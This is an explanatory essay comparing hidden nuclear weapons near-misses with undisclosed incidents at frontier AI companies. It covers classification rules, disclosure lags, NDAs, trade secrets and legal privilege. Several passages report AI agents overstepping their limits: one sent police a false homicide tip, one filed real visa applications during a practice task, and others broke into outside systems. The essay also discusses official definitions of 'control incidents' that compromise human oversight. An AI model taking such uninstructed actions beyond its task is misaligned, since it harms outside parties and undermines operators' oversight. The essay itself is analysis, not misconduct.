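# Classified nuclear near-misses and undisclosed incidents at frontier AI companies

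## What counts as a near-miss, and when is it hidden?

Governments with nuclear weapons have several times come close to an accidental detonation, and perhaps to an accidental war, and they have often kept the details secret for decades. Companies that train the most capable AI models now have dangerous incidents in testing and internal use, and they can keep those private too, though by different means. In January 1961, a US bomber carrying two thermonuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. For decades, the government kept secret a 1963 document in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. In July 2026, a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports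 that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October.

A near-miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Nuclear near-misses are accidents, false alarms or misjudgements that could have led to a detonation or to war. A lab incident is an unintended and potentially dangerous event involving the models or security of a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable models. It can happen in training, testing, internal use or deployment. Lab incidents include both near-misses and events that do damage.

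Calling an event a near-miss means judging what could have happened but didn't, and the organisation best placed to make that judgement is usually the one that would look worst for making it. Official definitions try to avoid this problem by listing things an observer can check, such as a burnt weapon or a broken rule. These definitions only partly solve it, and what they leave out affects how many events are counted.

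### Broken Arrow and Bent Spear

The Pentagon sorts nuclear mishaps under code words. Broken Arrow is the term for a nuclear weapon accident, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Accident and Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (1993) lists the results that make an unexpected event an accident:

- an accidental or unauthorised launch, firing or use of a nuclear-capable weapons system
- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation
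- a non-nuclear detonation or a fire in a weapon or nuclear component
- radioactive contamination
- the jettisoning of a weapon or component
- a public hazard, "actual or perceived"

Bent Spear is the term for a "significant incident" that falls short of an accident. Under the same directive, an event qualifies if it damages a weapon badly enough to need major rework or recertification, if it requires immediate action for safety or security, or if it "could lead to a nuclear weapon accident" and senior officials ought to know. That last criterion is the closest the directive comes to the idea of a near-miss. An event also qualifies if it may provoke an adverse public reaction or release classified information by mistake, though these criteria concern embarrassment and secrecy more than danger. The remaining two terms are Empty Quiver, for the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon, and Faded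 Giant, for a reactor or radiological accident.

These categories fit the ordinary idea of a near-miss badly, because they include accidents that could not have caused a nuclear explosion and may leave out the events that came closest to war. In February 1958 a B-47 bomber damaged in a collision dropped its bomb into the water near Savannah, Georgia. That is a Broken Arrow, yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* (2008) notes that the bomb lacked its nuclear capsule and so could not have produced a nuclear explosion. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013) reserves the Broken Arrow report for accidents that do "not create risk of nuclear war". Its wider definition of an accident still requires an event that involves a weapon or its components, which would exclude a false warning on a radar screen.

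The accident terms do not cover misjudgements either. Drollette (2023) writes that the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer was realistic enough that Soviet leaders went to high alert, "possibly" bringing the world to the brink of nuclear war, in *Introduction: Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings*, which opens a special issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The hedge is fair, since historians still argue about how close it was. The accident terms would leave out the episode either way, because no weapon burned or went missing.

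The choice of term also changes the count. The United States officially recognises 32 Broken Arrows. Drollette reports that Eric Schlosser, a journalist who obtained accident records from the government, thinks the true number is probably in the hundreds. Labels may explain part of the gap, because the Pentagon files some similar accidents under Bent Spear or Empty Quiver while everyday speech groups them all together, but they don't explain why Schlosser had to request the records.

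People also disagree about how frightening the list should be. The Pentagon, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says there has never been "even a partial inadvertent US nuclear detonation", despite the severe stresses that these accidents put on the weapons. That record could be read as proof that the designs work, but Schlosser concludes from the declassified reports that no system of safeguards will ever be fully effective. The magazine attributes the record to procedures, designs and luck, "probably" some of each. The outcomes alone cannot settle the dispute. To tell whether a bomb's design or a single switch prevented an explosion, an investigator needs the technical report, which governments classify.

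### Control incidents and control near-misses

For AI, the official vocabulary is only weeks old. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own to pursue a goal. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). They use the current administration's term, "super intelligence" (SI), for what most people would call advanced AI.

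NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to act. An event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

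The agencies define a near-miss more narrowly than everyday language does. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. By the agencies' definition this looks like a full control incident, as Hoefer argues, because the model left its assigned task without being told to, though in everyday language it is at most a near-miss. A control near-miss would be, for example, a gap in the practice environment that an engineer found and closed before any application went out.

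This is wider than what NIST proposed in slides from May 2026, which divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm resulting from their misuse or malfunction. A malfunction that hurt nobody would not clearly have fit the second category. The October text drops the requirement of harm, so companies are more likely to learn something from it.

The definition also deliberately excludes cases where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads or plants a backdoor in the model. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed and don't regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident, so what matters is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. TechRadar's *NIST published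 the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. Both articles have a point, since engineers need to separate the two causes to work out why a model misbehaved, but the owner of a damaged system suffers the same loss either way. The term "lab incident" covers both kinds of incident, along with thefts and leaks in which no agent did anything.

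The definition leaves room for discretion because the actions must be "significant" and the rules they break may be "implicit". A company that never wrote a rule down must decide afterwards, in private, whether the rule existed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices ask companies to share control incidents and near-misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The practices create no penalty for not reporting. Legal duties apply to a different category, the "critical safety incident" under California, New York and Illinois law.

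### Five dates

"Hidden" needs as much care as "near-miss", because an event can be hidden from some people and not from others. Five dates describe the history of any such event:

1. when the event happened
2. when the responsible organisation noticed it
3. when the organisation told the affected party
4. when an authority, such as a regulator or a government department, learned of it
5. when the public learned of it

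The detection lag is the time from the event until the responsible organisation discovers it, and the disclosure lag is the time from the event until the public learns of it.

For example, the model sent the Philadelphia tip on 18 July, and TechRadar reports that Anthropic did not detect it for 72 days, which puts the discovery at 28 September. The police heard in early October. They were both the affected party and a public authority, so the notification dates for the two are the same. The public learned of the tip that same month, a disclosure lag of roughly twelve weeks, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for more than ten of those weeks.

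The dates don't always fall in that order. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced the July 2026 breach of its systems before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. There can also be two dates of public knowledge, since people may hear of an event long before they hear how dangerous it was. The public knew about the Goldsboro crash before it knew how close the crash came to causing a nuclear explosion.

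### Concealed or merely unnoticed

A hidden event may be concealed, meaning the organisation knows about it and withholds it, or unnoticed, meaning the people responsible do not know about it. The two look identical from outside, and people who are angry about a delay tend to confuse them. The Philadelphia police criticised what they described as a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but nearly all of that time passed before the tip was detected.

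Nuclear incidents can go unnoticed too. In August 2007, an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, an incident known as a Bent Spear. The missiles sat on the ramp at Barksdale Air Force Base for nine hours before anyone realised what they were, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Counting the time before the flight, the warheads went without proper security for about a day and a half. It is disturbing that a military with strict custody rules could lose track of six warheads. Still, warheads are listed in an inventory, so somebody was bound to look for them eventually. An AI agent's stray action may be one entry among a great many in a log, with no missing object to prompt a search.

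Undetected and undisclosed events need different remedies. A law that compels disclosure does not help with an event that no one has noticed, and better monitoring does not make a company or a ministry disclose what it finds. An organisation that expects trouble from what it finds also has a reason not to look very hard. Silence after discovery is not always concealment, because investigators need some time to establish what happened. The week or so between Anthropic's discovery and its call to the police is hard to describe as a cover-up.

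When governments and companies conceal incidents, they use different legal means. Classification is a government's legal power to restrict information, with criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure. US law puts nuclear weapons information in its own category, Restricted Data, which the Department of Defense directive defines to include all data on the "design, manufacture, or use" of the weapons. Corporate confidentiality is looser and relies on contracts with staff and partners, trade secret law, legal privilege and silence. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request the records of US federal agencies, subject to exemptions, and Schlosser used it to obtain some of his accident documents. It does not cover private companies.

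### What was at stake

Nothing that an AI company has disclosed so far compares with Goldsboro. A thermonuclear explosion in North Carolina would have killed many people within minutes, and a war begun by mistake in 1983 could have killed many millions. Even accidents without a nuclear explosion could be deadly. When a B-52 and a tanker aircraft collided near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, seven airmen died, and the conventional explosives in two of the four bombs went off and released radioactive material.

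The AI record is much milder. TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, including Services Australia's Medicare portal. In tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in July, agents took 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the test results as a failure rate for products on sale, since the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities.

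These AI incidents matter mostly as evidence of what could follow. In 1961 people knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a town, and the secret was how close one had come to exploding. With AI, the size of the danger is in dispute, and when a model files forms on a live government site while its operators think it is practising, researchers learn something about how more capable models might behave with more access. The record includes only the incidents that someone noticed and made public, so its harmlessness should be treated with some caution. The same TechRadar author counts more than 80 incidents, based on company reports and other documented cases.

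## How does classification keep nuclear near-misses from the public?

Many of the gaps in the public record of nuclear accidents exist because officials knew about an event and restricted access to information about it. US officials can do this under a presidential order, which covers national security information in general, or under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers information about nuclear weapons. A report on a nuclear bomb that caught fire can easily fall under both.

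### Who may classify, and for how long

The US *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they authorise in writing to classify information. The official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, foreign relations and the vulnerabilities of installations. Any nuclear weapon accident would probably fit at least one of them.

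Most classified documents are never judged individually. Anyone who quotes or summarises a classified document must copy its markings onto the new one, which is called derivative classification. If one official classifies the location of a bomb, every later memo that mentions the location must be classified too. In 2017, the last year with official figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

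The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. This ban is hard to enforce from outside. The order encourages people to challenge a classification they think improper, but only if they already have authorised access to the document. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document, but they have to describe it well enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult if they have never heard of the accident. An official who wants to avoid embarrassment can also usually give another reason for classifying an accident report, because it will nearly always contain something about a weapon that qualifies for protection.

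Every classified document is supposed to have an end date, normally within 25 years. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the 25th year, unless an agency head exempts specific information. Several of the exemptions could cover nuclear accidents, such as those for information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction or would seriously harm relations with a foreign government. Most exempted records are declassified at 50 years, but those that would reveal key weapon design concepts can stay secret for 75, and an interagency panel can approve a further extension. The rule did not exist in 1963, when McNamara's document about Goldsboro was new, but under it the three dates would have been the end of 1988, 2013 and 2038.

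In practice the wait can be longer. For a group of related records, the waiting period starts from the date of the most recent one. If a document contains another agency's information, that agency may also get to review it, and according to the Knight Institute article, these referrals cause delays that last decades. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an August 2026 Air Force notice that mentions frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Records without permanent historical value can stay classified until the agency is due to destroy them, so the public may never see them. Routine paperwork on minor incidents could well fall into this category.

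The 2009 order still appears to be in force. In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) described automatic declassification under it as the current procedure. In September 2026, the Knight Institute article described classification as resting almost entirely on executive order, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. On 5 October 2026, the deputy head of the Pentagon, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents. The trial may speed up the work, but a department cannot change the time limits in a presidential order by memo.

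### Secret from the start

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information becomes Restricted Data as soon as someone produces it, without any official deciding to classify it. Historians therefore call it "born secret". The executive order on classification lets agencies exempt information from automatic declassification after 25 years if a statute forbids it, so Restricted Data stays secret until officials remove it from the category.

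The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the category's origins in *Restricted Data*, his history of American nuclear secrecy. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' review, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists believed after the Second World War that only an end to secrecy would bring real security. The bomb's remaining secrets were largely matters of engineering that any country with uranium and enough money could work out. The military and most politicians thought the physicists were naive. Congress passed a law much like the one the physicists had opposed, with severe punishments for anyone who revealed the new class of secrets.

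Those penalties matter for near-misses because explaining how close a bomb came to exploding usually means explaining how the bomb works. At Goldsboro, three of the four switches in one bomb's arming sequence had triggered by the time it landed. An engineer who explained that in public in 1961 would have been describing the arming sequence of a weapon in service.

The law can also apply to people who never held a clearance. In the 1970s the journalist Howard Morland worked out one of the last technical secrets of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopaedia articles and conversations with physicists. The government took him to court over his article, although it had already declassified the secret by mistake.

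### Neither confirm nor deny

The Pentagon also keeps the locations of its nuclear weapons secret, which affects what the public learns about accidents. Under the wording it published in 1981, reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), officials normally neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons are present at any specific place. The policy only works if they give the same answer everywhere, because if they denied having weapons at the bases that had none, a refusal to answer would reveal the others.

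Officials can therefore report a crash in full without mentioning that a bomb was aboard. Under the 1981 text, they "may or may not" disclose a weapon's presence, depending on "the possibility of public hazard or alarm". This wording is broad enough that a fear of alarm could be a reason either to tell people that there was no danger or to tell them nothing.

The Pentagon's summary of nuclear accidents leaves out some overseas locations, and its introduction attributes such gaps to diplomatic considerations. In July 1956, for example, a B-47 bomber slid off a runway and hit a storage building that held several nuclear weapons. The summary gives the location only as "Overseas Base". The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, identified the base as Lakenheath in eastern England and reported that four crewmen died. It also quoted a retired Air Force general who thought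 part of eastern England could have become a desert if the bombs' conventional explosives had gone off. That is hard to believe given the Pentagon's account that the building held no nuclear capsules, without which the bombs contained only natural uranium. But in 1956 people living near Lakenheath had no official account to check such a claim against.

### Officials and engineers who were not told

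Classification also kept information from people inside the government. People with a clearance can see a secret only if they need it for their job, and agencies divide sensitive information into compartments so that no one person sees too much. Harry Truman, who had looked into rumours of the atomic bomb project as a senator, learned of the bomb 12 days after he became president. In 1951 Defense Secretary George Marshall refused to tell the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy how many bombs the country had and where they were, although its members had a legal right to know. He argued that sharing this information even with cleared legislators would endanger the country.

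*Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an online essay on nuclear planning, accepts that dividing secrets into compartments limits how much any one spy can give away, and notes that the United States, as an open society, was probably easier to spy on than the Soviet Union. But it criticizes how officials drew the boundaries. They divided information by military service and agency rather than by task, so planners duplicated one another's work and made mistakes that nobody else could catch.

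The same division affected accident records, although the essay is about stockpiles and war plans. Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens were the leading safety engineers during the Cold War at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, including safety devices. Schlosser told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, that neither man had seen a 225-page Defense Department record of nuclear weapon accidents and incidents until he showed them the copy he had obtained through a document request. They had not heard of many of the events in it, and reading it greatly upset them.

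This is Schlosser's account of their reaction, and the two men surely knew about some accidents from other sources. Even so, it was a serious failure, because an engineer who designs a safety switch needs to know how often crews drop bombs, set them on fire or pull out the wrong wires, and the military had that information on file. The laboratories sometimes learned of such mistakes by luck. In 1960 the physicist Harold Agnew, later the director of Los Alamos, was visiting a NATO base when he saw handlers start a bomb's arming sequence by mistake while unloading it from a plane.

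Perhaps nobody decided to withhold the document from Sandia. Under a need-to-know rule, information isn't shared until someone asks for it, and Sandia's engineers couldn't ask for a document they didn't know about. Fear of enemy spies could not have been the whole reason they didn't have it, because Sandia's staff already worked with far more sensitive weapon designs.

### The list of 32

The official list of US nuclear accidents shows what these rules allow the public to learn. The Pentagon published it in stages. The first version, released in 1968, contained 17 accidents, according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014). The Air Force released 26 summaries in 1977. In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, after a worker dropped a wrench socket, and the Pentagon prepared a summary of that accident too. Researchers from the Defense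 and Energy departments then searched the records in December 1980 and January 1981 and brought the total to 32. The list was in print by 1981 and was the first disclosure of some of the accidents, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

The researchers also removed events that did not meet the definition of an accident. One entry from 1968 described a Titan missile burning in its silo in Washington state, but they found that only a small rocket had fired and that the missile and warhead were undamaged. In another, a warhead came off a missile aboard a Navy ship, fell about eight feet and was dented. They reclassified that event as a significant incident.

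In the introduction, the Pentagon described the list as complete "to the best of our knowledge", while admitting that the services' early reporting rules had varied. The list has several known omissions. Maggelet and Oskins, who study these accidents, point to four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The Pentagon told the press about at least two of them at the time, so secrecy can't be the explanation. They may have been left out because the list covers "operational weapons", while the Thors were carrying warheads for nuclear tests.

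The Pentagon's list omits a fire at Lakenheath in January 1961, and that omission is harder to explain innocently. When a pilot started an F-100 fighter, the plane dropped its fuel tanks onto the runway. The fuel ignited, and the flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosives could detonate. Schlosser, who discovered the accident through a document request, told Drollette that the US and British governments both denied it had happened. The list does include an almost identical F-100 fire at a "Pacific Base" in 1959. That fire was less dangerous because the bomb's nuclear capsule was not near the plane, which made a nuclear explosion impossible.

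In other cases the Pentagon listed the accident but left out the most important fact about it. Its summary of Goldsboro reports that one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, that the other broke apart and that no explosion occurred, but it does not mention the arming sequence. Claims that a bomb had nearly exploded were already public. The Center for Defense Information's 1981 commentary quoted the physicist Ralph Lapp, who said that a single switch had prevented the explosion, and the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who said that five of six safety devices had failed. According to the later account, three of four switches triggered. Without the technical report, readers in 1981 could not tell who was right, and the official summary contained no evidence for either man's claim.

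### Why the other counts are so much higher

After Goldsboro, officials told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that there had been more than 60 accidents involving nuclear weapons since the Second World War, including two accidental launches of nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles, according to a *Newsweek* report that the Center for Defense Information cited. The official list contains 21 accidents up to and including Goldsboro, and none is an accidental missile launch. If *Newsweek* was right, the government either applied a much stricter definition later or left out two events that seem to meet its own definition, which includes the accidental launch of a nuclear-capable weapon if it could create a risk of war.

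The document that surprised the Sandia engineers lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. The list of 32 includes 21 from the same period. Most of the gap comes from the longer document's broader definition, which includes minor mishaps. Schlosser describes some of its entries as "very, very mundane and trivial" and others as serious.

The highest figure comes from a 1970s study that Schlosser has attributed to Sandia. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, the study found that at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. That number counts weapons, whereas the others count events. A B-58 bomber that caught fire on an Indiana taxiway in 1964 was carrying five nuclear weapons, so the accident counts once on the official list and would count five times in a study like this one. The difference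 between 1,200 and the official 32 is therefore not the number of accidents the Pentagon hid.

None of these figures is a count of near-misses. Schlosser says that 16 of the 32 official accidents could not have led to a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the weapon was incomplete, and he gives the Pentagon some credit for including them anyway. A lightning strike that left a nuclear-armed missile undamaged would not count as an official accident, although it might be far more likely to cause an explosion than the loss of a bomb with no nuclear core. Crews also left some of the worst moments unrecorded, so declassification cannot reveal them. A weapons designer told Schlosser about technicians at a Florida air base who accidentally charged an atomic bomb's firing unit and were terrified that it would go off.

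The Pentagon published the definition behind the figure of 32 and mostly applied it, so Schlosser goes too far in calling the figure "completely arbitrary". His own much higher estimate is plausible, but it depends on what counts as serious, and he admits there is no way to produce an exact number.

Much less evidence is public for other countries. The Soviet government published no comparable list, so Schlosser can only infer from its high rate of industrial accidents that it must have had Broken Arrows too. He also cites the 1957 explosion at the Kyshtym nuclear plant, which the Soviet authorities concealed. His inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. The Los Angeles Review of Books remarks that the United States built a security regime to rival the Soviet one. That may be a fair description of how the FBI investigated scientists, but it fits accidents less well, because the United States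 at least published a flawed list and allowed a journalist to demand a longer one.

### What the secrecy protected

Governments had real reasons to keep some of this information secret. An enemy who knew where weapons were could target them, and a saboteur who knew that a particular switch tended to fail could exploit it. Design details might help another country build a bomb. Enemies and allies may also doubt an arsenal that keeps having accidents, which could weaken deterrence. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* adds that leaks could create public pressure on a president to make bad strategic decisions.

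These reasons are strongest for the technical explanation of how a safety device failed, as long as the same device is in service. According to Schlosser, engineers later found defects in other switches identical to the one that had held at Goldsboro. Publishing the details in 1961 could have helped a saboteur. But the argument weakens with age, and by the Pentagon's account most of the weapon systems in these accidents had left service by 1981.

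A base that lost a bomb in a fire probably has others, so there was some reason to keep its name secret while the weapons were there. But the locations were not very well hidden. In the 1980s William Arkin, a former Army intelligence officer, worked out the number and locations of US nuclear weapons from public documents and by snooping around, and Soviet intelligence could presumably have done the same. The people who lived next to the weapons on foreign soil probably knew the least about them. If they had known more, they might have demanded that their governments remove the weapons, but keeping the locations secret for that reason protects a policy from voters rather than a weapon from an enemy.

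Officials had already admitted the general danger, which weakens the deterrence argument for secrecy. A 1962 government handbook on nuclear weapons said that an accidental explosion was always possible. The same year John McNaughton, a senior defence official, said that the United States could not rule out such an explosion triggering a nuclear exchange. If these admissions did not make enemies fear the arsenal less, disclosing that a bomb in North Carolina had come close to exploding probably would not have either.

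There is little reason to withhold the rest. An enemy gains almost nothing from learning that a crew made a mistake, that a fire contaminated a runway or that a bomb nearly exploded, as long as the account leaves out the wiring. Secrecy also protected the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. Besides keeping quiet about accidents, the commission played down the harm that radiation and nuclear waste did to Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, and suppressed documents about doctors injecting terminally ill patients with plutonium.

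Schlosser argues that secrecy also made the weapons less safe, since improvements tend to follow accidents, "especially after there was public knowledge about these accidents". The Pentagon's explanation of why it stopped flying armed bombers around the clock in 1968 provides some evidence for this. It gave accidents as the first reason, "particularly those at Palomares and Thule", ahead of cost and the arrival of better missiles. Those were the two overseas accidents the public knew most about, but they were also the only two that spread nuclear material widely, so it is difficult to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the damage.

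Goldsboro suggests, by contrast, that officials could learn from an accident without telling the public. The government kept the details secret, but according to the Center for Defense Information it still fitted many new safety devices to its weapons afterwards and encouraged the Soviet Union to do the same. It is hard to see why officials who were willing to discuss bomb safety with their main enemy left Sandia's own safety engineers waiting for a journalist to show them the accident record.

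## How do AI companies keep incidents inside the company?

An AI company can start by saying nothing about an incident, because its records are already private and few laws oblige it to report what happens in its own tests, whereas a US official who wants to keep an accident secret has to fit it into a legal category and mark the document. But other people know about the company's incident, including staff, former staff, contractors and often the organisation whose systems an AI agent reached. Companies have several ways to keep these people quiet, but each one binds only some of them.

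### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it. The owner doesn't have to register the secret, and nobody reviews the claim unless it reaches a court. Ordinary classified documents are supposed to have a declassification date, but a trade secret, like Restricted Data, has no end date and lasts as long as the company can keep it secret.

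An account of a lab incident usually contains something that qualifies as a trade secret, such as the design of a model or the layout of the company's internal systems. The bare fact that an agent got into another organisation's computers fits the definition poorly. Competitors might learn something from it, but avoiding embarrassment is not the kind of value the law describes. Trade secret law is therefore a good reason to leave details out of a report, but a weak reason for not reporting the incident at all.

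OpenAI limited what outside investigators could publish about the July 2026 Hugging Face breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that the company allowed them thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' recorded reasoning, for intellectual property reasons. Their private report to OpenAI had over 100, and they paraphrased some of the rest in the public report. OpenAI also had them black out part of the name one agent had given itself. They believed the cuts did not affect their conclusions, but readers cannot check the paraphrases against the original text.

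Criminal trade secret law is narrower than the law on classified information. Stealing a trade secret can be punished by up to ten years in a US prison, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit. That would be hard to prove against an employee who described an accident to a newspaper.

### What employees sign

Companies rely more on contracts with their staff. Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to reveal internal information, whether or not it is a trade secret, and employees who break them can be fired. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, which sets out how staff report wrongdoing, lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct.

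A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if every fact behind the criticism is public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been giving departing employees an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses. It barred them for life from criticising the company and prohibited them from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

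Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. The New York Times later reported that he was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity, most of what he owned.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the provision, that it should never have been in any document and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company papers that made it harder to believe he had not known. In April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents of the holding company that managed the equity, which gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' holdings or stop them from selling. In a separate letter, the company told departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep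 their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. Altman may well have signed the long founding documents without reading every clause, but other senior people at the company had made the threat in writing to individual departing employees.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units. It released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause bound both sides, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. That July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make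 legally protected disclosures.

Nobody has shown that the exit agreements hid a particular incident. They more likely stopped the people who knew the company best from describing it as careless. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who didn't criticize the company was content or had been silenced. Altman's point that nobody lost any equity is less reassuring than he may have meant it to be, because the threat of losing it could silence everyone who signed even if OpenAI never cancelled any.

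### Lawyers and outside testers

Legal privilege protects what a company and its lawyers tell each other when the company seeks legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that it can also cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The tax authorities wanted the questionnaires that Upjohn, a drug maker, had sent its managers about payments to foreign officials. The Court ruled that the questionnaires were privileged but the underlying facts were not, so the government could still question the managers directly.

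A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. This gives a company a reason to have its lawyers commission the technical investigation after a serious incident. The tactic sometimes fails. After a breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to find out what had gone wrong. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing the bank, partly because Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work.

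For AI incidents, legal privilege matters most for frank internal material about who ignored which warning and when. It cannot hide an incident from someone who already knows enough to ask about it. *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to keep its records of the summer's breaches. How much of the frank material they get to read may depend on how much of OpenAI's own inquiry went through lawyers.

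Outside testers may also know about incidents. AI companies hire contractors to build and run some of their tests, normally under confidentiality terms. The Inquirer reported that one contractor, Irregular, worked for both Meta and Anthropic. Meta said that Irregular had wrongly allowed a model to reach the internet during a test, and that the model had broken into a real company with the same name as its fictitious target. Anthropic said the same mistake was involved in three cases in which its own models broke into outside companies. A contractor in this position could see that two clients share a problem before either client does, but a strict confidentiality clause could stop it from warning them. Irregular has said it resolved the issues and is developing new standards for safe testing.

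Government testers can be freer to publish than testers a company hires. The company can try to negotiate over what a public body publishes, but it can't set terms as it would with a supplier. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, published its own account of what agents did in its July tests, including an Anthropic model that had reached a software project run by outsiders.

### Accounts that leave out the name

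A company can also disclose an incident without naming the affected organisation. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations, it did not name them, and Meta did not name the company its model had entered. In October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named when its review of past activity turns up an incident. If an organisation is not named, OpenAI publishes a general account of what it found and what it did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

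It is reasonable to let victims decide whether to disclose a break-in, because a company that admits to one may lose customers or attract more attackers. But when the victim stays silent, the AI company is the only public source. Journalists cannot ask an unnamed victim whether the AI company's account is complete, and the victim's customers cannot find out that their data may have been at risk. The Pentagon's accident list had the same weakness when it gave the site of the 1956 Lakenheath crash only as "Overseas Base".

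A company can't keep an incident private if the victim discloses it, as Hugging Face did in July. After an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticised how long the company had taken to notify his government.

### Saying nothing

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI technologies from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

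The two people told the Times that the executives saw no need to announce the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. OpenAI later said it had addressed the incident and shared it with the board.

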